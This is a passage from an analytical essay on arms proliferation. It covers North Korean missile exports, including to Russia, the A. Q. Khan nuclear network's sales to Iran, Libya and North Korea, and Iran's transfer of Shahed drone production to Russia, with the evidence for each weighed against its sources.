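Some knowledge also flowed back to North Korea. An unnamed American official told *Time* in 2005 that Iran might be sharing data from its missile tests with North Korea. At a parade in October 2010, North Korea displayed medium-range missiles whose nose cone looked identical to one already seen on Iranian missiles. Pollack writes that by then the relationship resembled joint development more than a sale, with Iran and Syria as the main partners. All three countries wanted missiles that could get past American and Israeli defences, and he thinks security increasingly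 mattered more to North Korea than money.

### The reactor in Syria

North Korea's most dangerous known transfer to Syria was nuclear. In 2008 American intelligence officials said that Syria had carefully hidden a reactor intended to produce plutonium, and that North Korea had been helping with the project since 1997. The project ended when Israeli aircraft bombed the site in 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that it very likely was one.

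North Korea had been delivering missiles to Syria for about six years when the project began, and Pollack notes that its nuclear trade seemed to run through similar channels. The missile business had given North Korea a customer, routes and personal contacts, which made nuclear sales easier. A willingness to sell missiles does not always lead to nuclear sales, however.

This case is not in Kroenig's data, but it is some evidence that money can motivate nuclear help. Pollack points out that by 2011 North Korea was well ahead of Syria and Iran in nuclear technology and had little to learn from working with them, but it always needed money. He feared that North Korea might sell enrichment equipment to a broad range of Middle Eastern governments, as it had once sold Scuds. No sales on that scale have come to light.

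The reactor could have produced plutonium for years, so it would have given Syria a more lasting capability than any shipment of missiles. Syria might also have lost control of the reactor, because Islamic State fighters seized much of the surrounding province in 2014, during the Syrian civil war. North Korea could hardly have foreseen that in 1997, and could have done nothing about it.

### Missiles for Russia

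For a decade after Pollack's study, North Korea's trade in complete missiles seemed to have ended. Russia then became a customer when it ran short of ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and it has been firing North Korean ballistic missiles since at least December 2023. Most are KN-23s, short-range missiles that resemble Russia's Iskander.

Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to report breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) cites one member's estimate that North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, along with up to nine million artillery shells and rockets. If the estimate is right, Russia received about as many missiles in one year as all of North Korea's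 customers received between 1994 and 2009.

These numbers come from governments that support Ukraine. The Open Source Centre, a research group that tracks the ships, puts the number of shells and rockets at 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, which suggests that the official figure may be high. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and confirmed that it was North Korean. One missile documented in August 2024 contained a part stamped "113", which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, the missile was made and used in under eight months, so North Korea was not only supplying old stock.

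Ukrainian officials said the first missiles performed badly. Prosecutors reported that about half of those fired up to late February 2024 veered off course and exploded in the air. In *The KN-23 Goes to War*, Van Diepen (2026) doubts that so many failed in flight, because all 19 KN-23s that North Korea launched at home between 2019 and 2024 seem to have reached the point of impact. He finds the reports of poor accuracy more credible. His best guess is that Ukrainian jamming cut the missiles off from satellite navigation and that Russia helped North Korea overcome the jamming. According to one MSMT member, Russia has also supplied data on the missiles' performance, which has improved their guidance.

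The problem may not be solved. In August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, suggested that Russia was firing few KN-23s because it was still testing and correcting them, as the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал reported in *Росія випробовує КН-23 від КНДР та вдосконалює їх через неточність*. Almost all the public evidence comes from the Ukrainian government, which has the radar data and the debris but also an interest in alarming South Korea and the United States.

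Van Diepen thinks North Korea has probably gained most from practice. Its soldiers have watched Russian crews move, hide and fire mobile launchers under attack, and have likely operated a launch unit themselves. This would make North Korea's missile force harder to destroy in a war on the Korean peninsula, though he says the improvement is unproven and its size uncertain. The transfer may have improved North Korea's abilities more than Russia's, because Russia already had a similar missile and needed more of them.

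In return, MSMT members report, Russia has sent North Korea at least one Pantsir, a mobile air-defence system, as well as jamming equipment and training. North Korean tankers called at a Russian oil terminal 43 times between March and October 2024 and are thought to have collected more than a million barrels, twice what the UN allows North Korea to import in a year. Russia has also opened banking channels and taken in North Korean labourers, some of them reportedly to make drones. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) devotes more pages to labourers in Russia than to those in any other country. Russia may also have aided North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction in return. The European Union sanctioned Russian entities in October 2026 for allegedly contributing to those programmes, according to *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian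 targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026).

Deliveries seem to have come in waves. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that North Korean missiles had struck Zaporizhzhya on 11 August 2026. If confirmed, the attack would mark a resumption of their use, according to Chapple's *The North Korean Missiles Russia Is Using Against Ukraine*. The same month, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Reports credit North Korea's newest missile of terror with 2.5-ton warhead* that Russia might receive up to 150 more, including a heavier type, the KN-30. On 16 November Zelensky said that dozens were arriving every month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *North Korea ramps up ballistic missile supplies to Russia*.

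Ten days later Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that North Korea had suspended deliveries in October. This is hard to reconcile with Zelensky's statement unless he was describing the months before the pause. According to the agency, a Russian deputy foreign minister had offered to help ease tensions between the two Koreas, and North Korea's foreign minister demanded that Moscow explain its policy towards the South. Reuters could not verify any of these claims, according to its report *Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian intelligence says North Korea has stopped sending troops and missiles* (2026) adds that official sources in Russia and North Korea mention no disagreement and that visits have continued.

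If the pause is real, North Korea gave up hard currency, at least for a while, over a political grievance. That would suggest money is not its only reason for selling missiles.

### A seller with little to lose

North Korea also fits Kroenig's three predictions about suppliers rather well. It could not invade Iran or Syria, it shared an enemy with both, and it was not under the protection of a superpower that opposed the sales, so those sales cannot show whether money or strategy mattered more. The sales to Egypt, Yemen and the Emirates are better evidence. All three were on good terms with the United States and arming them did nothing to weaken it, so money is the obvious reason for those sales.

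Poverty made the money from missile sales attractive to North Korea, and isolation reduced what it risked by selling them. The United States first put sanctions on North Korean missile exporters in 1992, and the UN banned all the country's arms exports in 2009. Such measures threaten a government that trades freely with the West, but North Korea had less to lose with each new round. The sanctions also closed off legal ways of earning foreign currency, which made illegal ones more valuable.

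The effect of the regime's longevity is harder to assess. Three generations of the Kim family have sold missiles, and sales rose and fell with demand while the family stayed in power. No government with different interests replaced them, so North Korea still had the factories and was still willing to sell when Russia sought missiles in 2023. But an equally durable regime might never have entered the trade if it had been much richer, and a new government in Pyongyang might have kept selling if it had been just as poor.

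## The A. Q. Khan network, a leak from a state programme

North Korea's government chose to sell missiles, but it is much less clear that Pakistan's government chose to sell nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021), the metallurgist whose laboratory enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, began offering that technology abroad in the mid-1980s, and he and his partners sold it to Iran, North Korea and Libya. *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005) calls this the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever.

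### How a buying network began to sell

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Uranium enriched to about 5 per cent can fuel a power station, and the same machines can enrich it further, to weapons grade. Khan learned about centrifuges at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm he joined in 1972. FDO worked for Urenco, a consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to supply their nuclear power stations.

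India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. Late that year he was assigned to translate documents on Urenco's newer German designs, and he had them to himself for 16 days (Laufer, 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

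The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, suggests that the list of suppliers may have mattered more than the blueprints. Pakistan had too little industry to make centrifuges without foreign parts. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) describes Khan's agents taking the stolen drawings to Urenco's suppliers, asking the price of a part and then offering 50% more. European governments had few ways to intervene. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research institute, reports that no export ban covered unfinished centrifuge tubes, so two Dutch companies could deliver 6,200 of them even though their government had asked them not to.

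Khan said that his laboratory was making enough highly enriched uranium for weapons by early 1983. In January 1984 he met Libyan officials and offered to sell them the technology. By then his network knew how to get sensitive goods past export controls and needed few changes to send them to countries other than Pakistan.

Pakistan was also replacing its first type of centrifuge, the P-1, with the faster P-2, so Khan had old machines to sell. He reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services missed the change completely because they thought he was working only on Pakistan's programme. His European and South African partners had their own reason to help, since they earned far more from exports than they had from Pakistan's orders, according to a dossier that the Independent Institute quotes.

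### Iran and Libya

Iran was the first major customer. In 1987 its officials met members of the network in a Dubai hotel and paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Khan was not there, and Corera reports that he received less than a quarter of the money. European businessmen seem to have driven the deal after realising they could also sell elsewhere what they sold to Pakistan.

The Iranians then struggled to get parts, and around 1993 they came back for complete machines. The network sent about 500 P-1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s, some of them retired from Pakistan's plant, and later sent drawings of the P-2. A middleman told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, calculate that 500 P-1s could produce in a year only about a quarter of the enriched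 uranium needed for one bomb.

The designs were more useful to Iran than the machines because Iran could copy them. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz in February 2003, they found a set of installed centrifuges and a hall with room for about 50,000 more. One inspector had worked at Urenco in the 1970s and recognised the design at once. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network.

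In *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012), Scott Kemp, a centrifuge expert at Princeton, says that Khan was "consciously selling junk", including rejected drawings and broken parts, and that his customers' engineers soon saw they would have to reinvent the centrifuge. This can be reconciled with more favourable views of what Khan sold. Iran took about 16 years to get from its first purchase to a pilot plant, so it did not buy a working capability. But it did buy a design that it knew had worked elsewhere, which spared it much of the research.

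Libya spent far more and got less. It turned down Khan's offer in 1984 because it lacked the engineers and industry. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya bought some designs and components in 1991 but felt they were not worth the price. A UN embargo then left much of the equipment stuck in Dubai. Libya returned to the network in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200.

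In 2000 Libya ordered 5,000 P-2 centrifuges, and later raised the order to 10,000. It also bought a workshop for making parts, so that it could eventually move production to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) estimated in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that a plant of that size could have enriched enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The American government said that Khan earned $100 million from the deal.

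When Libya abandoned the programme in December 2003, it could not assemble a single P-2 because the parts it had received included no rotating ones. It had tested one P-1 successfully and begun connecting others into groups, but had not completed any group. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a weapon either. As with the Nodong missile, the result depended heavily on the buyer's own engineers. Albright and Hinderstein believe that the network's technical support could have got the Libyan plant running in four or five years, but that estimate is hard to check because nobody had sold a whole enrichment plant this way before.

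Khan had less success elsewhere. In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq an atomic bomb within about three years for $150 million, but the Iraqis suspected a trap, and the Gulf War soon ended the discussion. Syria's president says he rejected a written offer in 2001. Corera found no evidence that Khan dealt with al-Qaeda, although other Pakistani nuclear scientists met its leaders.

### Workshops in other countries

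The Libyan order was too big to fill in secret at Khan Research Laboratories. Each P-2 centrifuge has about 100 different parts, so 10,000 centrifuges needed about a million. Khan gave the job to Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had worked with him for years, and Tahir divided it among workshops in several countries. Each workshop made only certain parts, which went to Dubai under false paperwork and then on to Libya. Most of the workers probably did not know what they were making.

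The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in Malaysia. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with it for 25,000 aluminium components. The largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company was a son of the man who became Malaysia's prime minister in 2003. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this. SCOPE supplied only about 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African firm built the equipment that moves uranium gas in and out of the centrifuges. The firm's owner admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for an enrichment plant.

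The IAEA lists 13 countries as sources of parts and equipment. Most were democracies, including Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain and Switzerland. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to restrict nuclear exports. In this case, membership helped the network, because firms in those two countries could buy from other members with almost no checks.

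The penalties were light. Breivik and Toft counted about 15 people charged in eight countries by early 2007, with sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's from university, ran firms that sent Pakistan about one shipment a week through the 1990s despite repeated official warnings. A court sentenced him to four months and a large fine. Prosecutors often had to prove that a seller knew where an ordinary-looking part would end up, and intelligence agencies were reluctant to share the evidence.

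Democracies also contributed to these transfers, although their governments did not choose to. The designs and Khan himself came from a secret military programme, but the network bought most of its expertise and machine tools from open economies.

### Centrifuges for missiles

North Korea's part is the hardest to reconstruct, because its government denied the purchases and IAEA inspectors had no access. Khan admitted sending centrifuges, drawings and technical data to North Korea. In late 2010 the country showed American visitors what appeared to be a working centrifuge plant, with machines that resembled the P-2. It already had plutonium for weapons, and enrichment gave it a second source of bomb material. It is still unclear whether the centrifuges were payment for the Nodong missiles that Khan's laboratory turned into the Ghauri.

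There is a good deal of evidence that Pakistan traded centrifuges for North Korean missiles. Pollack reports that Khan later admitted sending centrifuges as part of the payment. Khan went to North Korea at least 13 times, often with military staff from his laboratory. Pakistan nearly ran out of foreign currency in 1996, which would have made barter attractive, and visits between the two countries became more frequent afterwards. In 2001 American satellites detected a Pakistani cargo plane loading missile parts near Pyongyang.

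Pervez Musharraf, the general who took power in Pakistan in 1999, said in 2004 that his country had paid for everything with money. American officials could not prove otherwise. In 2003 the State Department sanctioned Khan's laboratory over missile deals but said it had too little evidence to sanction it over nuclear deals. Breivik and Toft report that Clary doubted the theory because Pakistan had better missile technology from China by 1997. He thought Pakistan more likely wanted North Korea's expertise in extracting plutonium.

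Clary's objection is weaker for Khan's laboratory than for Pakistan as a whole. China was working with Khan's bitter rival, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, not with his laboratory. Pakistan may have had little need for the Nodong, but Corera explains that Khan needed a missile of his own to keep his funding and prestige, and North Korea could supply one.

In December 2003 Khan wrote to his wife that a Pakistani general had taken a $3 million bribe from North Korea and then told Khan to send "some drawings and machines". If North Korea paid cash for the centrifuges, they were not simply payment for missiles. A barter with bribes on the side seems the most likely arrangement, since it would explain both stories, but much of the evidence for it comes from Khan, who kept changing his account.

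### A Chinese bomb design with three owners

In 1966 China tested a nuclear warhead on a missile. About 35 years later, Libya had drawings of what appears to be the same warhead.

China and Pakistan began exchanging nuclear technology in 1976, on terms that Mao Zedong and Bhutto agreed shortly before Mao died. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) describes Khan briefing Chinese officials on European enrichment technology when he came to Beijing for Mao's funeral. Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant. Smith and Warrick's *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, drawing on Khan's written accounts, reports that in return a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. The Deccan Herald quotes a passage in which Khan also told his wife that "the Chinese gave us drawings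 of the nuclear weapon".

China's government denied helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. American officials had suspected otherwise for years, and in 1983 State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan make bomb material and possibly design a weapon. According to the Wisconsin Project's *A New China Syndrome*, the Americans knew the design well enough to build a model of the bomb and show it to Pakistani diplomats. But the National Security Archive (2004), which publishes declassified files, says that no public evidence conclusively tied China to Pakistan's weapons until Libya gave up its papers.

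Libya had received those papers from the network in late 2001 or early 2002. It handed them over in shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Warrick and Slevin (2004), in *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China*, reported that investigators had traced the papers to China. Some pages were in Chinese, and others were handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers mocked the head of the rival Pakistani commission, so they probably worked for Khan. China had evidently passed on some of its tacit knowledge along with the drawings.

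The papers covered almost the whole weapon. Libya said it never acted on them, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The warhead was too big for Libya's Scuds, but Albright and Hinderstein note that it would have fitted Iranian and North Korean missiles. Both countries deny receiving the design.

China made the first transfer deliberately, to a friendly state that shared its enemy, India, but probably nobody in Beijing wanted Libya to have the design. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, about a decade before the onward transfer. Neither that change of policy nor Libya's surrender of its copy could bring back all the drawings, and nobody knows how many copies remain. The IAEA found that the network kept much of its sensitive information in electronic form, including material on weapon design, and that some members had papers more up to date than a related one found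 in Iran. Corera says that members began burning centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai in 2002.

### Rogue, policy or tolerated business

Kroenig's data list all three sales as help from Pakistan, which implies that the state chose to make them. Pakistan officially says that Khan acted alone. Most of the people who would know had something to hide, and their accounts conflict. The main testimony is in Pollack and in Breivik and Toft.

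| Witness | Account | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, on television (2004) | He was responsible, and the sales were unauthorised | He later said that the military had written the statement |
| Khan, in a letter to his wife (2003) | One general asked him to supply Iran, and another took North Korea's bribe | He expected to be arrested and wanted to share the blame |
| Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official | In 1990 the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, said Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support fell short | Beg calls this a lie |
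| Robert Oakley, American ambassador | In 1991 Beg described an understanding with Iran: nuclear help in return for oil and conventional weapons | Beg says that civilian leaders controlled Khan |
| Benazir Bhutto, prime minister in 1988–90 and 1993–96 | She banned nuclear exports, and the army must have known of any | Khan said that two people close to her pressed him to sell to Iran |
| Musharraf | He had long suspected Khan but got no American evidence until 2003 | His own intelligence service had been investigating Khan for years |

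Clary argues that Khan was a rogue scientist. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports his view that the government would have risked far more than it could gain from the sales, while Khan and his partners had bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Pakistani investigators found that Khan had $8 million and several expensive houses. Money may not have been his only motive. Corera thinks he resented a system that allowed only some countries to have the bomb, and Pollack stresses his craving for admiration, since he spent much of the money on schools and monuments that bore his name.

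Someone in authority very likely knew about Khan's exports. The army guarded his laboratory, which had access to cargo planes and sent goods abroad without customs inspections. Beg has admitted that Khan told him of a shipment of used centrifuges to Iran. In 2000 the laboratory handed out brochures for nuclear equipment at an arms fair in Karachi, and its staff said that the government had approved every item for export.

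Still, official approval of one sale would not show that all of them were state policy. Beg had a motive to help Iran because he was openly hostile to the United States and wanted an alliance of Muslim states, and the army wanted missiles from North Korea. Libya offered the state much less, and Khan filled most of its order from abroad, continuing after he lost his laboratory. Corera concludes that Khan acted largely alone, but that officials probably had a good idea of the North Korean deal. He adds that Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, was writing reports on Khan by the late 1980s, which shows that it knew of his activities but doesn't prove that it ordered them.

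The evidence fits a private business that the state tolerated and that some officers used for their own purposes. The government had reasons to ignore it, since Khan ran the plant that made its bomb material and most Pakistanis considered him a hero. When investigators told Musharraf that Khan was corrupt, Musharraf declined to renew Khan's contract in March 2001 but made him a presidential adviser. Khan's business with Libya continued for more than two years after that.

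Pollack's suggestion that the network's fourth customer was India, Pakistan's enemy, bears on this dispute. The IAEA found records of shipments that it could not trace to any known buyer, and members of the network spoke of "the fourth customer". Most investigators looked to the Middle East. Pollack points out that Iran, North Korea and India are the only other countries known to run centrifuges like Pakistan's. Documents that India gave to potential suppliers describe a machine very close to the P-2. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa who supplied Khan's laboratory, also supplied India's programme from the late 1980s, according to a South African court document. Under interrogation, Khan gave two contradictory explanations of how India could have got the technology.

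If Pollack is right about the sale to India, that sale at least was not army policy, because no Pakistani general would have wanted to help India enrich uranium. But all of Pollack's evidence is circumstantial. The P-2 is a copy of a German design, and Khan's European partners could have sold that design to India without telling him. Corera thinks some of the businessmen, but not the network itself, may have worked with India on the side. Even that suggests the suppliers had little loyalty to Pakistan, whose programme had made them rich.

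Pakistan had given Khan money, secrecy and exemption from inspection so that he could get around other countries' controls, and these privileges also let him get around Pakistan's own. A state can therefore spread a capability without deciding to. Closer surveillance of its scientists will not prevent this if its rulers prefer not to act on what they learn.

### Decades of watching

Western governments knew about Khan from the start. Dutch intelligence was monitoring him in the early 1970s, and Laufer reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for nuclear espionage. An appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had never properly received the summons. He visited the Netherlands freely and repeatedly in the 1980s.

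The United States had other priorities after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan to get aid to the Afghan resistance. In July 1982 it sent a former deputy director of the CIA to tell Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that it had "incontrovertible intelligence" about his country's secret nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. But the aid continued. For several years American officials certified to Congress that Pakistan had no bomb, although Corera thinks it was fairly obvious by then that it did. Washington was no firmer with China. It raised the transfer of uranium and drawings with Beijing once, in private, and never imposed direct sanctions for it, according to Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009).

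At that stage the agencies were watching Khan buy for Pakistan and did not understand that he had also begun to sell. By about 2000, American and British intelligence had penetrated the network and had a reasonably good idea of the Libyan deal. Some officials then argued for listening longer, to identify the fourth customer and learn more about North Korea's missiles, while others wanted to stop the sales. Officials considered sabotaging the factories in Malaysia but decided against it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made nuclear smuggling seem more urgent but also made Pakistan an indispensable ally again.

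Libya broke the deadlock. It was already negotiating with Britain and the United States over its weapons programmes, but had not fully disclosed them. In early October 2003 the two countries arranged for the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to be diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. It was carrying parts for about 1,000 centrifuges. Corera reports that a British intelligence officer called his Libyan counterpart the next morning to ask for an explanation, and that Libya soon let British and American experts into its sites. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Britain and the United States dismantled and removed what was left of the programme in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

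American officials often credit the Proliferation Security Initiative with the seizure, and so does the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005). Corera says the seizure was an improvised part of the Libyan negotiations. His version seems more likely, because he can explain why the two governments stopped that ship when they did and then kept quiet about it.

Iran had meanwhile told the IAEA that its contaminated centrifuge equipment came from Pakistan. Early in 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell warned Musharraf that the United States would go public within weeks. Pakistan detained Khan, who confessed on television on 4 February and received a pardon the next day. He spent years under house arrest, and Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him.

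The search of the *BBC China* missed a container of centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004. The investigators found out only because Libya, which had by then changed its policy, told them.

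## Iranian drones and the factory handed to Russia

There is little doubt that Iran's government chose to arm Russia, whereas it is still unclear who in Pakistan approved Khan's sales. Iran supplied the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone with a range of about 2,000 kilometres, built by a state-owned Iranian company. In 2022 Russia was struggling to replace the cruise missiles it had fired at Ukraine and had little drone industry of its own. Until then, Russia had mostly been the seller in the two countries' arms trade, supplying Iran with tanks, aircraft and missiles.

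Russia received its first shipment of Iranian drones in mid-August 2022, according to *From Shahed to Geran* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. On 13 September, Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one of the drones near Kupiansk. The drone was made in Iran but carried a Russian name, Geran-2.

Iran at first denied supplying any drones for the war. On 5 November 2022 its foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, acknowledged sending Russia a small number but said Iran had done so before the invasion. If documents leaked later are genuine, Russian engineers began a ten-day visit to Iranian drone factories that same day to negotiate for a factory of their own.

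### The leaked contract

In February 2024 a hacking group called Prana Network published about 10 gigabytes of data from Sahara Thunder, a Tehran company that the US Treasury describes as the main front company for the Iranian defence ministry's drone sales to Russia. Forty-five of the documents concern its dealings with Alabuga JSC, which belongs to the regional government of Tatarstan. Alabuga JSC manages a special economic zone near Yelabuga, about 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. Russia founded the zone in 2006 to attract Western companies. When they began to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine, Alabuga turned to making drones.

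C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates conflict and illicit trade, reconstructs the deal from these documents in *Airborne Axis* (2025). It does not vouch for the documents. It could not find out who was behind the leak, and several of Iran's opponents had a motive. But it compared the documents with company records, ship and aircraft movements, and wreckage from Ukraine. The wreckage shows production moving to Russia in stages, as planned in the contract, so the outline of the deal is probably right even if some figures are not.

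The two companies reached their main agreement in November 2022, on roughly these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 6,000 drone kits; a factory able to make 2,400 drones a year |
| Localisation | At least 90 per cent of production to take place in Russia |
| Knowledge | Blueprints, source code, 300,000 hours of training in Iran and another 300,000 at Alabuga |
| Total price | 108.5 billion roubles, then about $1.75 billion |
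| Price per kit | About $193,000 in an order of 6,000, or $290,000 in an order of 2,000 |
| First investment | About $590 million paid to Iran in advance and $200 million for buildings at Alabuga |

Training was a large part of the deal. If the figures are in person-hours, they come to about 300 years of full-time work. Russia was paying for drawings and for the tacit knowledge its engineers would gain from people who already built the drone.

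Iran also seems to have charged Russia a high price. At $193,000 each, 6,000 kits cost about $1.16 billion, which leaves roughly $590 million of the total for technology and equipment. Iran has said a Shahed costs it $30,000 to $50,000 to make, so the price of a kit was roughly four to six times that. C4ADS thinks the kit price probably also covered some of the training, licences and infrastructure.

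Russia paid partly in gold. A handwritten form dated 16 March 2023 records almost 1.8 tonnes, worth $104 million, and a contract from April mentions just over two tonnes, which may include the first amount. Using gold kept the payments out of dollars and largely out of the banking system. The companies also sent money via a trading firm in the United Arab Emirates and the Dubai branch of an Iranian bank. Khan's network had used Dubai in much the same way. At least 50 containers of cargo crossed the Caspian Sea from Iran to Russia.

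The deal fits both common explanations for why governments supply weapons. Iran was under heavy sanctions and needed money. Like Russia, it also saw the United States as an enemy, and it could never have invaded Russia and had no superpower patron to object. These are the conditions Kroenig's theory would predict. Iran also wanted Russian weapons in return. In June 2023 John Kirby, a spokesman for the US National Security Council, called the relationship a "full-scale defense partnership" in which support flowed both ways.

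### From kits to mass production

The plan was for Russia to rely less on Iran at each stage. According to *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026), Iran had reportedly delivered 600 complete drones by July 2023, and Alabuga had assembled another 300. Of the 6,000 drones due by August 2025, Alabuga was to make about 1,300 with airframes built on site and about 4,000 with both airframes and major components built there. The contract differs slightly, listing 6,000 kits, but Iran's share was also meant to shrink under it.

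In late 2021 the site consisted of two unfinished buildings intended for something else. By early 2026 Bermudez and colleagues counted up to 116 buildings on 2.8 square kilometres in satellite images, along with 67 finished housing blocks that could hold about 20,000 workers. They conclude that Russia expanded production ahead of schedule.

Estimates of output are less certain, and most come from Ukrainian intelligence. The contract implied about 200 drones a month. *We Must Cut Off the Labor Sources of Russia’s War Machine* (The Moscow Times, 2025) cites a Ukrainian estimate that Russia was making up to 170 a day, or more than 5,000 a month, in May 2025. In November 2025, RBC-Ukraine reported a capacity of up to 2,700 Geran-2s a month, plus a large number of decoys. The higher figure may include decoys, which the lower one excludes, and this could explain much of the gap. Bermudez and colleagues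 cite reports of more than 5,500 a month in March 2026, but add that satellite images cannot confirm a production rate.

The number of launches is a rough check on the production estimates. Russia launched more than 6,000 drones at Ukraine in July 2025, which it could hardly have done without producing thousands a month. Even the lowest recent estimate is more than 13 times the production rate in the contract.

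Russia's current output is harder to estimate. CSIS reports that Russia cut back attack-drone production in 2026 while it converted its lines to new jet-powered models. Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia's jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026) gives a Ukrainian air force figure of 2,800 launches in August 2026 and calls it a record. That figure may cover only jet-powered drones, since the total for July 2025 was higher.

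The price fell as production moved to Russia, though estimates differ on how much. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) gives an import price of $200,000, close to the figure in the leaked contract, and a later Russian cost of $35,000. Press reports in 2025 put the cost at about $70,000. Neither cost is directly comparable with the import price, which included Iran's profit and probably some of its know-how. Since Iran said it could build the drone for $30,000 to $50,000, most of the apparent saving may be the mark-up that Russia no longer paid.

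CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that fewer than one in ten Shahed drones hit their targets. At $35,000 per drone, each hit costs more than $350,000. CSIS still considers the Shahed the most cost-effective weapon in Russia's long-range arsenal, because Russia can launch large numbers almost daily and wear down Ukraine's defences.

### Changes under fire

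Russia has modified the drone as well as copied it. In 2023 a subsidiary of the state-owned arms company Almaz-Antey opened a second production line in Izhevsk, where engineers replaced many of the Iranian parts with Russian and Chinese ones. CSIS finds that the Izhevsk drones are better made than the Alabuga ones, which are more experimental. It is unclear whether the two plants compete or cooperate, but they have sometimes arrived at the same solution.

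According to CSIS, a change to the drones typically starts when someone attaches a commercial part to a finished one and Russia launches it at Ukraine. The factories make the part standard if it helps and drop it otherwise. In November 2023, for example, Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail, probably to report the drone's position. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version, and by the end of that year it had moved inside the body. A Starlink satellite terminal found on one drone in September 2024 never became standard.

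From 2025, Russia also fitted the drones with radios that let them relay signals to one another. The first Gerans had flown a fixed route to a fixed target and could not report back. The radio network let an operator in Russia watch live video from a drone and redirect it in flight.

Most of these changes were responses to Ukrainian countermeasures. Ukraine jammed satellite navigation, so Russia fitted antennas that resist jamming and kept replacing them as the jamming improved. This did not always work. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May, partly because of a flaw in one of the new antennas, according to what appears to be a Russian technical report. By January 2025, Russia was using a better design made in China. The cycle of adaptation could be very short. A Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a receiver installed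 only a week earlier.

Until 2026, however, all these changes fitted inside or onto the original Iranian airframe, which was too weak to fly at jet speed. Russia then designed new airframes.

| Version | First reported | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Geran-2, imported | September 2022 | An Iranian drone with a Russian name |
| Geran-2, Russian-made | 2023 | Assembly at Alabuga from Iranian parts; more Russian and Chinese parts at Izhevsk |
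| Geran-3 | Early 2025 | A Chinese jet engine in the old airframe, which doubled the top speed to about 480 km/h |
| Geran-4 | 2026 | A stronger airframe that can manoeuvre at high speed |
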